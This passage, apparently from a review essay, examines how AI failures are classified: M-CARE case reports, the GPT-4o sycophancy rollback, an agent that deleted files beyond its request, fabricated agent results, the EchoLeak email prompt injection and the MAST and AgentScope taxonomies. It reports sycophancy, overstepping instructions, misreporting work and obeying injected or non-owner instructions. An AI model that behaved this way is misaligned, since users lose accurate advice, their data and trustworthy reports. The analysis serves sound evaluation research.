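A medical case report describes one patient's illness, treatment and progress in enough detail for other doctors to recognise a similar case. Its main use is to draw attention to something new. CARE, a group that publishes guidelines for writing these reports, says in *Case Reports* that they have been milestones in the understanding of AIDS, Zika virus and the side effects of thalidomide. A single report cannot establish how common an illness is. It also cannot prove that the treatment worked, since the patient might have recovered anyway.

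Jihoon Jeong's M-CARE (2026) adapts this format to AI models and applies it to 20 cases. Each report has 13 sections: identification, presenting concern, clinical summary, observation context, model history, examination findings, diagnostic formulation, differential diagnosis, axis assessment, treatment considerations, model perspective, prognosis and follow-up plan. The differential diagnosis compares rival explanations, and the model perspective records what the model wrote about its own behaviour.

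M-CARE's diagnoses rely on a distinction from *Model Medicine*, Jeong's earlier paper, between a model's Core and its Shell. The Core is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The Shell is what surrounds the weights when the model runs, mainly its instructions and environment. A company that gives one model different instructions for answering customers and for writing code has put two Shells around the same Core. Anyone who can edit the instructions can change a Shell in minutes, but changing a Core requires retraining or replacing the model.

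Each report assesses the model on four axes, an arrangement Jeong took from DSM-III. The axes are the Core, the Shell, the fit between the two, and the context, which includes the conversation so far and the type of task. For example, telling a cooperative model to be ruthless would put its Shell in conflict with its Core.

Jeong sorts the cases by cause because the same symptom can need different remedies. Malaria and typhoid, for example, both produce fevers but need different treatments. Two of the cases apply this argument to AI. M-CARE's *Persistent Delusion Under Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash played a merchant in a simulated world with no economy. Over 150 turns, it chose to trade about nine times out of ten, despite receiving 540 failure messages. M-CARE calls this a delusion, but it is also a loop. In a different experiment, Anthropic's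 Claude Haiku barely changed its behaviour under any persona or pressure. M-CARE's *Double Robustness* attributes Flash's rigidity to its Shell and Haiku's to its Core. If that is right, new instructions should correct Flash's rigidity but have no effect on Haiku's.

M-CARE has five categories. One covers the side effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Another covers Shells that override the Core, and a third covers context and memory problems. A fourth, on Core identity and plasticity, describes how far a model's character changes under pressure, which is not always a disorder. The last, "Stress, Methodology, & Boundary Conditions", contains cases with no common cause.

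Jeong also grades the evidence for each case. Eight cases are at Level 1, which covers anecdotes and models' own reports. Eleven are at Level 2, which covers structured observation with partial controls. One is at Level 3, which covers controlled experiments that change a single variable. None is at Level 4, which requires another research group to repeat the result.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

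OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), even supported outright delusions. This is sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. That Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

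OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This explanation is plausible given a 2023 Anthropic study, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, in which models of human preferences often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

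The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

The timing is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it does not show which change in the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To confirm it, the company would have to train several versions of the model, each leaving out a different change, and compare them.

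M-CARE's *GPT-4o Production Rollback* (2026) diagnoses "RLHF Over-Optimization Syndrome", a disorder of the Core, and concludes that new instructions could not have contained it. But OpenAI had first changed the instructions on Sunday night, to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", and did not report that this failed. The rollback began the next day, too soon to tell whether instructions would have been enough. M-CARE's report cites only OpenAI's first statement, the April blog post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which doesn't mention the Sunday change. OpenAI described that change in a longer post on 2 May. M-CARE also quotes OpenAI as calling the model "excessively sycophantic and obsequious", a phrase that appears in neither post.

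The claim that the syndrome needs a Core remedy is hard to test because the diagnostic criteria make it true by definition. The criteria require that instructions fail to contain the behaviour and that the developer has to roll the model back or do something equivalent. If a new system prompt had stopped the behaviour in GPT-4o, the case would not have counted as the syndrome.

### An agent that never asked

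In the Clarification Aversion case, an AI agent called Hazel_OC reported that its human partner, Ricky, had asked it to "clean up the project folder". It deleted 14 files, renamed eight and reorganised three directories, but Ricky had only wanted it to delete the .DS_Store files, which Mac computers create automatically. Hazel_OC posted this account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and a daily digest called *What AI Agents Are Talking About* reprinted it.

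According to the post, the agent then logged every instruction for 30 days and scored each one for ambiguity from 1 to 5. It scored 76 of the 312 instructions at 3 or higher, which it considered ambiguous enough to warrant a question. It had not asked about any of those 76, and had guessed correctly on 41 of them (54%).

| Ambiguity score | Instructions | Right | Wrong but harmless | Wrong, causing rework |
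|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 34 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Hazel_OC estimated that the rework took 136 minutes of its own time and 51 of Ricky's, and that asking 47 questions, at 45 seconds each, would have taken 35 minutes. But it could not have known beforehand which guesses would go wrong. Asking about all 76 instructions would have taken 57 minutes, which is less time than the agent spent on the rework but perhaps more than Ricky did.

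The post's numbers and dates are also inconsistent. The figure of 47 is the sum of 16 errors that caused rework and 31 lucky escapes, but the table contains only 19 harmless errors. The folder incident, which supposedly prompted the audit, happened "three weeks ago", yet the audit lasted 30 days and the trial of a remedy took another ten. The agent might have reconstructed some of the log from older records, but the post doesn't say so.

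M-CARE's *Clarification Aversion Syndrome* (2026) repeats the main figures and gives three causes: RLHF trained the model to treat asking questions as a sign of incompetence, the agent was avoiding delays, and it relied too heavily on its memory of Ricky's habits. All three come from Hazel_OC's own post. M-CARE does not identify the model behind the agent, so nobody can check the claim about its training. The report also notes that the agent's instruction files never told it to ask questions. That omission could explain much of the behaviour without RLHF, but the online version of the report has no differential diagnosis in which to consider it. An engineer could compare the explanations by giving the same files to several models, with and without a line telling them to ask questions.

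Hazel_OC tried something similar on itself, adopting a rule to pause and confirm any instruction that scored 3 or higher. Over ten days it received 22 such instructions, asked eight questions and reported no rework. M-CARE considers this a successful treatment. However, the agent guessed on the other 14 instructions and reported no rework on those either, so the questions cannot explain the whole improvement. If all 14 scored 3, it would have had about an 18% chance of avoiding rework by luck, based on the rates in the table.

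A bigger problem is that all of this comes from the agent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of more than two million Moltbook posts, notes that outsiders cannot tell whether an agent is acting alone, following a person's directions or being operated by a person. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that the platform's most dramatic content, such as claims of consciousness, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of human prompting. Hazel_OC's audit is less dramatic, but Ricky could have designed it or written parts of it.

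Agents also misreport their work without human help. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. Moltbook may also encourage misreporting. An agent whose post appeared in the same digest as Hazel_OC's analysed its own upvotes and found that the most popular posts took something the audience already believed and added a number. In a related M-CARE case, Hazel_OC reports that upvotes drove 48% of the edits to the file defining its personality. If that is true, it is a reason to doubt Hazel_OC's other seven reports.

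*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) provides better documentation than Hazel_OC's post, which gives only totals. It describes a session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 model made three false or unverified claims about a research project, including one about what a program file did. The researcher checked the source documents and recorded each claim's line number and time in the session log, so anyone with the log can find them.

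### Told to win

M-CARE's one controlled experiment is much stronger evidence. In *Shell-Induced Behavioral Override (SIBO)*, Jeong and Luca (2026) had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, it gets five points and the other gets none.

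In ten matches without special instructions, the players cooperated about 95% of the time. In another ten, the researchers told one copy "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and told the other to defend carefully and never lose. Cooperation fell to about 20%, although neither instruction mentioned defecting.

The weights were identical in both conditions, so the instructions must have made the difference. The result also undermines the earlier diagnosis that Haiku resists its Shell. Jeong's explanation is that Haiku resists instructions in complicated settings but not in a game with only two moves.

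The size of the effect is less certain than "95% to 20%" suggests. The players react to each other, so one early defection can set off a long run of retaliation, and ten matches per condition is a small sample. The experiment also had no condition with neutral instructions, so it is unclear whether the competitive wording mattered or whether any instructions would disturb the cooperation. Jeong and Luca planned to test instructions ranging from neutral to aggressive.

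Whether the result is a disorder is also debatable. The copy told to win did so in six of its ten matches, compared with one in ten without instructions. M-CARE treats this as harmful because the two players together earn only two points when both defect, instead of six when both cooperate. But someone who wanted an agent to beat a competitor might be satisfied with this result.

The follow-up results contain errors. In one experiment, an aggressive Haiku played Claude Sonnet, a larger model with no special instructions. According to the report, there were 56 rounds of mutual defection and no betrayals (rounds in which only one player defects), and Sonnet defected only in retaliation. But if Sonnet only retaliated, Haiku's first defection must have been a betrayal. The report also lists a winner for one of the ten matches, although without betrayals every match would be a tie.

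Jeong then compared how much instructions changed behaviour across five games, using a "SIBO index" that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal).

| Game | Behaviour | Without instructions | With instructions | SIBO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Poker | Several choices, including folding before the shared cards appear | 52% folded | 91% folded (cautious strategy) | 0.65 |
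| Avalon, a game of hidden saboteurs | Average round of first sabotage, out of five | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
| Codenames, a word-clue game | Clues linking three or more words | 54% | 76% | 0.35 |
| Chess | Draws | 56% | 80% | 0.10 |

Jeong infers from this that instructions have less influence when a game offers more moves, when the model already knows the game well, and when the instructions concern long-term strategy rather than the next move. The index gives little support to this idea, though it is reasonable. As shares of the possible range, the raw changes in Avalon, Codenames and chess are almost the same: 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24. Jeong rescaled them to 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10, which moved chess from highest to lowest, so the ranking of these three games comes entirely from the rescaling. Jeong warns readers not to compare the distances between scores but calls the ranking robust.

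The instructions also differed. In chess, the model received five specific lessons, such as varying its openings, instead of a general order to be aggressive. The lessons, rather than the game, might explain the smaller effect.

### Taking one agent out of the sample

All eight of M-CARE's field cases concern Hazel_OC. Removing them is a rough test of whether the categories depend on that one agent.

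| Category | All cases | Without Hazel_OC |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of RLHF | 7 | 2 |
| Shell overriding Core | 4 | 3 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 0 |
| Core identity and plasticity | 3 | 3 |
| Stress, methodology and boundary conditions | 5 | 4 |

(The middle column adds up to 21 because one case belongs to two categories.)

No cases remain in the context and memory category. Two remain in the RLHF category: GPT-4o and M-CARE's *Medical Domain Sycophancy* (2026), which summarises a study in which several models gave correct medical information but abandoned it when users contradicted them. Both cases are about sycophancy, so that part of the category remains largely intact, but researchers had studied sycophancy long before M-CARE.

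Jeong acknowledges the problem and suggests that four of Hazel_OC's conditions might be aspects of one behavioural profile: not asking questions, not abandoning pointless tasks, not keeping promises and not lowering its confidence. Observing many agents would help settle this. If some failed to ask questions but kept their promises, that would be a reason to treat the conditions as separate.

A different sample would probably include different failures too. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, reports eleven case studies from two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and access to files. In some, agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Training, instructions or missing access controls could each cause this, and under M-CARE's scheme someone would have to find out which before classifying the failure.

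### Reconstructing an agent's mistake

Aviation analysts trace the causes of an accident through a chain that can run from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar chain for agents. It includes system factors, such as training and the developer's instructions, and contextual factors, such as a vague request or a broken tool. These lead to cognitive errors, the flaws in an agent's behaviour that come immediately before the harm.

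Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into four categories, which they say describe observable flaws and do not assume that agents have human-like cognition. In an observation error, the agent misses relevant information. In an error of understanding, it has the information but misjudges what it means. A decision-making error is a bad choice of goal or plan, and an action error is a failure to carry out the plan properly.

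The categories can be applied to the agent that keeps renaming files after finishing the job. Its behaviour is the same in every row of this table, but the logs differ:

| What the logs contain | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The file editor reported success, but the software connecting it to the model dropped the message | System factor |
| The message reached the model, but its reasoning never mentions it | Observation |
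| The reasoning takes the message to mean that only one file is done | Understanding |
| The reasoning accepts that the job is done but plans another round to be safe | Decision-making |
| The reasoning concludes that the agent should stop, but it sends another rename command | Action |

To choose between these, an investigator needs the tool's own log, the exact input that reached the model, the model's written reasoning and the commands it sent, all with timestamps.

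Even complete logs can leave doubt about why an agent ignored a tool's success message. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the agent might have noticed the message without mentioning it. The categories also overlap. Ezell and colleagues list failing to notice information under observation and failing to respond to a tool's feedback under action, and ignoring a success message fits both. An investigator could learn more by rerunning the task with the message made more prominent, which is why Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the model and its settings.

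Outsiders rarely get these records. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's request, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. The public reports on this flaw, known as EchoLeak, do not include the logs that might show which error occurred.

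The records may also have been deleted or never stored. When the framework appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do risky work, such as handling money, but recognise that this conflicts with privacy.

### Counting incidents

Public collections contain even less detail. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take their cases from news articles, and other databases rely on voluntary reports. A single well-documented case in such a collection can show that a kind of failure happens, and the collections can also give investigators ideas about causes. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a broad category can hide important differences. Two crashes of the same driverless vehicle might both be recorded as collisions,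 even if one happened after another car braked unexpectedly and the other after the vehicle misread a stop sign.

Incident collections cannot show how often a failure happens. If a database holds 30 reports of invented references and 10 of endless loops, invented references might be three times as common, or they might just be more newsworthy. Reporters are more likely to cover a lawyer who cites a fictitious case than an agent that spends an hour renaming files in a loop. A rise in reports from one year to the next could likewise come from worse systems, more users or more press attention.

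The GPT-4o episode has the same gap, even though OpenAI had far more data than any public database. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but in neither of its posts did it give the share of conversations in which the model was sycophantic. Mandatory reporting, which the EU's AI Act requires for serious incidents involving the most powerful models, should make collections less dependent on news coverage. It would still leave out minor failures and all successful tasks. To estimate a rate, researchers need to record both successes and failures on a set of tasks chosen without regard to how they turned out.

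## Labelling the records of agents at work

Agents that work through a fixed set of tasks leave records of their successes as well as their failures, whereas incident collections cover only failures. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used such records in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to build MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. They derived its categories from the records rather than starting from a psychiatric manual or any other existing list.

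### From 150 traces to fourteen failure modes

The first stage used 150 traces from five frameworks, software packages for running several agents together. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent works on existing code. In AppWorld, each agent operates one simulated service, such as email or a music player, for a supervisor. In AG2, two agents solved maths problems together.

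Six experts read the traces without fixed categories, following a method from social research called grounded theory. They described each faulty behaviour in their own words, compared the descriptions across traces and merged those that seemed to refer to the same problem. They stopped when they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this, but the traces averaged over 15,000 lines. Dividing 120 hours among 150 traces gives 48 minutes each, or more than 300 lines a minute. The experts must have skimmed much of the text, so they could easily have missed failures that show in only a line or two. They could also have missed rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 narrow labels, and random samples of 200 runs contained about 92% of the labels. Sycophancy and poor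 information sharing were among the slowest to appear.

Three annotators then tested the definitions by labelling the same five traces independently. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements and reworded, merged or dropped definitions. They did this three times and spent about ten hours in discussion. The list shrank from 18 failure modes in the first version to 14 in the last. The annotators' average κ in the final rounds was 0.88.

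| Group | Failure modes, with their share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design issues (44%) | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%); disobeying the role specification (1.5%); step repetition (15.7%); loss of conversation history (2.8%); unaware of termination conditions (12.4%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32%) | Conversation reset (2.2%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); task derailment (7.4%); information withholding (0.85%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%) |
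| Task verification (24%) | Premature termination (6.2%); no or incomplete verification (8.2%); incorrect verification (9.1%) |

The shares come from a larger collection of 1,642 traces covering seven frameworks. They are percentages of all the labels assigned and add up to 100%, so they do not show the proportion of runs in which each failure occurred. They also depend on which models the researchers ran. The 200 runs with CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, received almost seven labels each, while 200 runs with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder received about two and a half. The weakest model therefore affects the percentages most.

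### Agreement among the people who wrote the rules

A κ of 0.88 is far above the 0.48 that Boberg and colleagues found among doctors. Unlike the doctors, however, the three annotators had spent hours discussing each other's labels.

Suppose three annotators disagree about an agent that runs the same test twice, once before changing some code and once after. One labels this "step repetition" and the other two do not. After discussion, they agree that repeating a test is fine if the code has changed. In the next round all three will label such cases the same way, even if nobody added the point to the written definition. A new annotator who had only the definition might still get it wrong. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence that the definition is clear, even when the annotators label each new batch separately, because it partly reflects what they have learned about each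 other's habits.

The annotators also changed the definitions to remove disagreements. This is a sensible way to write definitions, but it makes the later scores a less independent test of them. Each round had only five traces.

Cemri and colleagues ran one harder test, in which they applied the finished taxonomy unchanged to new tasks and to two frameworks that had played no part in its development, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The annotators' κ was 0.79. This is good evidence that the definitions apply beyond the first five frameworks, but the test was small. The researchers released 21 traces, each labelled by three people, and 15 of those came from the earlier rounds, which leaves about six for this test. A test with annotators who had never met the researchers would show how consistently people can apply the definitions from the written text alone.

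Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as an LLM judge. When they gave it the traces and the definitions, its κ against the human labels was 0.58. Adding examples that the experts had labelled raised κ to 0.77. The increase suggests that the definitions leave out some of what the annotators had come to understand, though a language model may need examples more than a person would.

With the examples, the judge agreed with the humans on 94% of its decisions. But going by the other published figures, the humans marked a failure in only about 16% of cases, so a judge that never reported a failure would have agreed with them about 84% of the time. It is more useful to know that the judge found 77% of the failures the humans had marked, and that the humans had also marked 83% of the failures it reported.

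The judge cost about $1.80 per trace, which made the large collection affordable. It supplied the only labels for at least 1,432 of the 1,642 traces. Cemri and colleagues warn that the judge may confuse failure modes that have similar symptoms but different causes. For example, information may be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system dropped part of the conversation.

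### Loops and group failures without psychiatric names

MAST has two labels for loops. "Step repetition" means needlessly repeating completed steps, and "unaware of termination conditions" means failing to recognise when to stop. The agent that keeps renaming files fits both. Neither name suggests an inner condition, as "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" does, and an evaluator can check both labels against the trace.

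The group heading, "system design issues", attributes these failures to the framework. The runs with Qwen2.5-Coder partly support this. On the same 100 programming tasks, the judge found step repetition in 96 ChatDev runs but only 35 MetaGPT runs, and unawareness of termination conditions in 94 ChatDev runs but only 3 MetaGPT runs. The model was identical, so the difference must come from how the frameworks organise the work or how the judge reads their traces. ChatDev divides a job into conversations that continue until an agent writes a special marker, so a model that omits the marker may keep talking. The choice of model also matters, since CodeLlama repeated steps in 97 ChatDev runs and 99 MetaGPT runs.

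Loops are also a poor guide to whether a run succeeds. Cemri and colleagues compare successful and failed runs using percentages that fit 30 runs of ChatDev and 30 of MetaGPT, with 22 of the 60 succeeding. If those counts are right, step repetition appeared in 8 of the 38 failed runs (21%) and 4 of the 22 successful ones (18%). An agent can waste money repeating steps and still produce a working program.

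The researchers call some other failures more "fatal", notably unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding, because they appeared only in failed runs. But the first occurred in only four runs and the second in only two. If the labels had been scattered at random over the 60 runs, the chance of all of them landing on failed runs would have been about 15% for the first and about 40% for the second.

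Groupthink is not among MAST's 14 failure modes, though two of them cover parts of it. "Ignored other agent's input" applies when an agent disregards what another agent tells it, and "information withholding" applies when an agent does not share useful information. In one AppWorld trace, the agent in charge of the phone service did not tell the supervisor what format the username required. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues use this trace as an example of withholding, but "failing to ask for clarification" and "step repetition" would fit too, and MAST allows several labels for one trace.

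The arithmetic discussion from the start of the report is harder to label, because the agent that gave up the right answer hadn't withheld information or ignored another agent. An evaluator might choose "incorrect verification", which is accurate but leaves out the group's influence. Plain names are easier to apply than psychiatric ones, but here they leave the same gap as *Psychopathia Machinalis*. The two group labels account for less than 3% of the failures, perhaps partly because most of these frameworks divide work among roles and seldom ask agents to debate an answer.

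MAST also deliberately leaves out hallucination. Cemri and colleagues treat it as a limitation of the underlying model and concentrate on failures that better system design might prevent. *TRAIL* (2025), another taxonomy based on traces, lists hallucination among reasoning errors and has a separate category for agents that invent a tool's output or misunderstand what the tool does. That distinction is useful for repairs because a search tool's log can expose a made-up search result, but not a false statement that the model produced from memory.

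### Changing the systems

Cemri and colleagues used the labels to choose repairs for two systems. In ChatDev, they had seen the chief product officer end discussions with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checking agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task. In a separate, larger change, they sent the work back for revision until the chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews, with a maximum number of rounds to prevent an endless loop.

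| Version | ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval coding test | AG2 with GPT-4, maths | AG2 with GPT-4o, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New instructions | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New organisation | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The paper's main gain of 15.6 percentage points is a rise from 8 of 32 tasks (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). Two equally good systems, each with a one-in-three chance of success on every task, would differ by five tasks or more about 23% of the time. On HumanEval, the same change added only about two points.

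The maths results are firmer, because the researchers used 200 problems and repeated the test six times. Both changes produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o. The new instructions also helped with GPT-4, but the new organisation, which added a separate problem solver, coder and verifier, made no clear difference. A fix that works for one model may therefore do little for another, even if their failures have the same label.

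It is also hard to say which part of the new instructions worked. They included a step-by-step check of the answer, which follows from the labels about verification, but also an instruction to "breathe deeply" and another on what to write if a problem lacked necessary data. The instruction about missing data would help with any unanswerable problem in the set, whether or not the model checked its work.

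Both case studies compared the repaired systems with the originals, so the gains show how much the repairs helped, but not whether an engineer who read the same traces without MAST would have made equally good repairs. An engineer could easily notice without a taxonomy that the product officer kept ending meetings early. Researchers could measure what the labels contribute by giving two groups of engineers the same failing system and traces, supplying labels to only one group, and comparing the repaired systems.

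Engineers seem to like having categories. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a different taxonomy of faults and includes a survey in which one respondent said the taxonomy provided "a helpful mental model" for analysing failures. Another described agents that keep running after solving the task and call outside services until they hit a usage limit. These comments show that the categories match what people meet in practice, but engineers may find a taxonomy helpful without repairing systems any faster.

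*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a different criticism, that developers cannot use MAST to tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures to expect. Cemri and colleagues do report some patterns, such as AppWorld often stopping too early. They suggest this may be because it has no fixed sequence of work to show when a task is finished. But they found this after running the system, so for now the labels are better for describing a system's failures than for predicting them.

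### Finding the faulty step

MAST's labels apply to a whole run, so an engineer cannot use them to locate a mistake within 15,000 lines. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to locate the mistake without classifying failures by type. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer real-world questions, many requiring web searches. For each failure, three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

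The experts spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their own annotations. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. The task is hard because the definition depends on what would have happened if one step had been different. The experts judged this by reading logs and revisiting web pages. To be more certain, they would have had to correct the step and rerun the system.

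Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. In one method the model read the whole trace at once, in another it read the trace step by step, and in a third it repeatedly narrowed the trace to the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step, so an engineer who relied on the model's answer would start at the wrong step about six times out of seven.

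*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a taxonomy improves on this. Its taxonomy has ten failure modes, including "step loop" and "termination miss", which closely resemble MAST's two labels for loops. The team's program, AgentScope, first converts a trace into a graph in which each step has a stated purpose, an action and a result. It then runs a separate check for each failure mode. In the check for "action mismatch", for example, a language model judges whether the purpose of one step fits the tool the agent used next. Finally, the model picks the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

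The main test used successful runs with one of the ten failures inserted into each, so the correct diagnosis was known. This produced 303 failed traces. The table shows the proportion of traces in which each method found the exact step of the failure when the model had no access to the original task's solution.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once, no labels | 2.1% | 3.3% |
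| Step by step, no labels | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Whole trace at once, with the taxonomy in the instructions | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| AgentScope | 30.0% | 31.4% |

Simply giving the model the taxonomy improved results by only one or two traces out of 303 over the same method without labels. When the model also had the solution to the task, the labels did not improve GPT-4o's results and slightly worsened GPT-5.1's.

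AgentScope's gain of about 28 points is much more impressive, and the taxonomy contributed to it, since each failure mode became a check with its own question and evidence. But the program also reorganised the trace, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this from that of the taxonomy. Running AgentScope's graph with a single general question, such as whether anything went wrong at this step, could help separate them.

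AgentScope was also better at naming the type of failure, getting about 45% of cases right compared with about 20% for a model that had the taxonomy in its instructions. Random guessing among ten equally common types would be right 10% of the time. An answer counted as correct if any of the predicted types matched, which favours a method that predicts several.

The test suits AgentScope unusually well because the inserted failures came from the same ten categories as its checks. Its advantage is smaller on Zhang and colleagues' traces, which are a fairer test. With GPT-4o, AgentScope beat the best method without labels by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of system and whether the model had the solution. With GPT-5.1, the two were about equal.

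Bi and colleagues attribute some of this to different ideas of which step counts as the failure. Suppose a research agent misreads a date at step 4 and builds a table from it at step 9, and a checking agent approves the table at step 15. Zhang and colleagues' experts would mark step 4. AgentScope looks for the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome, and with GPT-5.1 it often chose a later point in the chain, such as the faulty check. *Aegis* (2025), which classifies 142 failed traces, marks the first subtask that the agent failed to complete. All three answers could be useful. An engineer needs to know about step 4 to prevent the mistake and about step 15 to stop it from reaching the user.

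The AgentScope test measured diagnosis, so it does not show how many systems an engineer could repair with the results. It also does not help in judging Zhu and colleagues' 2025 work on debugging agents, which Bi and colleagues mention as another attempt to have language models find root causes. Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope only with Zhang and colleagues' methods and a variant of one of them.

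Of the ten failures, loops take AgentScope the most computation to detect. The check compares suspicious stretches of the trace in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of stretches. A full diagnosis took from 25 seconds for a four-step trace to more than 12 minutes for one with 120 steps. Simple rules can save some of this work. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses a program to sort out technical faults, such as a tool call that the software cannot read, and keeps the LLM judge for errors that require understanding the task. A rule could just as easily catch an exact repetition of a failed command.

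### How failures have shifted in newer models

All of MAST's traces come from models released in 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to two later models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, but the percentages it reports for its own traces are the same ones Cemri and colleagues had already published. They appear to be copied from the original, so they can't be used to tell whether failure rates differ in the later models.

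*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 20 models given the same 1,000 tasks. Each task required tools such as search engines, databases and calendars, which the models reached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. An LLM judge gave each of about 6,900 failures one main label from a list of 11. Four of the labels concern tool use, and the other seven are "cognitive", which here covers errors such as misunderstanding the task or stopping too soon. The cognitive labels accounted for 63.3% of the failures.

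| Share of each model's failures | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 41.4% | 3.6% | 36.3% | 3.8% |
| Faulty synthesis | 11.2% | 19.8% | 8.7% | 25.0% |
| Logical error | 2.0% | 11.2% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| No tool use | 3.0% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| Failed error recovery | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Hallucinated facts | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 7.9% |

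The older model in each pair often stopped before it had gathered all the information it needed. The newer model rarely stopped early, but more of its failures came from combining the information incorrectly, which Bandi and colleagues call faulty synthesis.

When one share falls, the others must rise, so the table could give a false impression that synthesis got worse. Opus 4.6 passed 76.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 79.1%, which means about 232 and 209 failures. Faulty synthesis therefore rose in number as well as share, from about 20 cases to 52, while early stopping fell from about 84 to 8. This doesn't mean that Opus 4.7 is worse at combining information, because a model that stops halfway never gets the chance to make a mistake in the final step.

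The pass rates of the two Claude models differ by about two points, so an evaluator would need the labels to see how much the failures had changed. A developer who had added a rule to stop the older model from finishing early would gain little from the same rule in the newer one. It would be more useful to check the newer model's final answer against the tools' output. Bandi and colleagues recommend both kinds of check, though they used the labels only to analyse failures after they had happened.

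The labels depend on one judge's choice of a single main fault. The judge also saw an expert's solution, with instructions to accept other valid routes to the answer. Three models scored the answers, and the pass rates they gave each model differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points. This comparison checked only the scores, not the diagnostic labels.

Some of the categories would also be hard to separate. If a model skips the search and makes up a date, both "no tool use" and "hallucinated facts" fit, so hallucination may account for more than the 4.1% of failures labelled that way across all the models. Loops have no label of their own, so a model that keeps retrying the same failed call comes under "failed error recovery", along with one that gives up. The rise in that category from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could therefore mean more loops or fewer. Because each task has a single agent, MCP-Atlas cannot show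 whether newer models are better at sharing information or taking each other's input into account.

### Fifteen failure modes without traces

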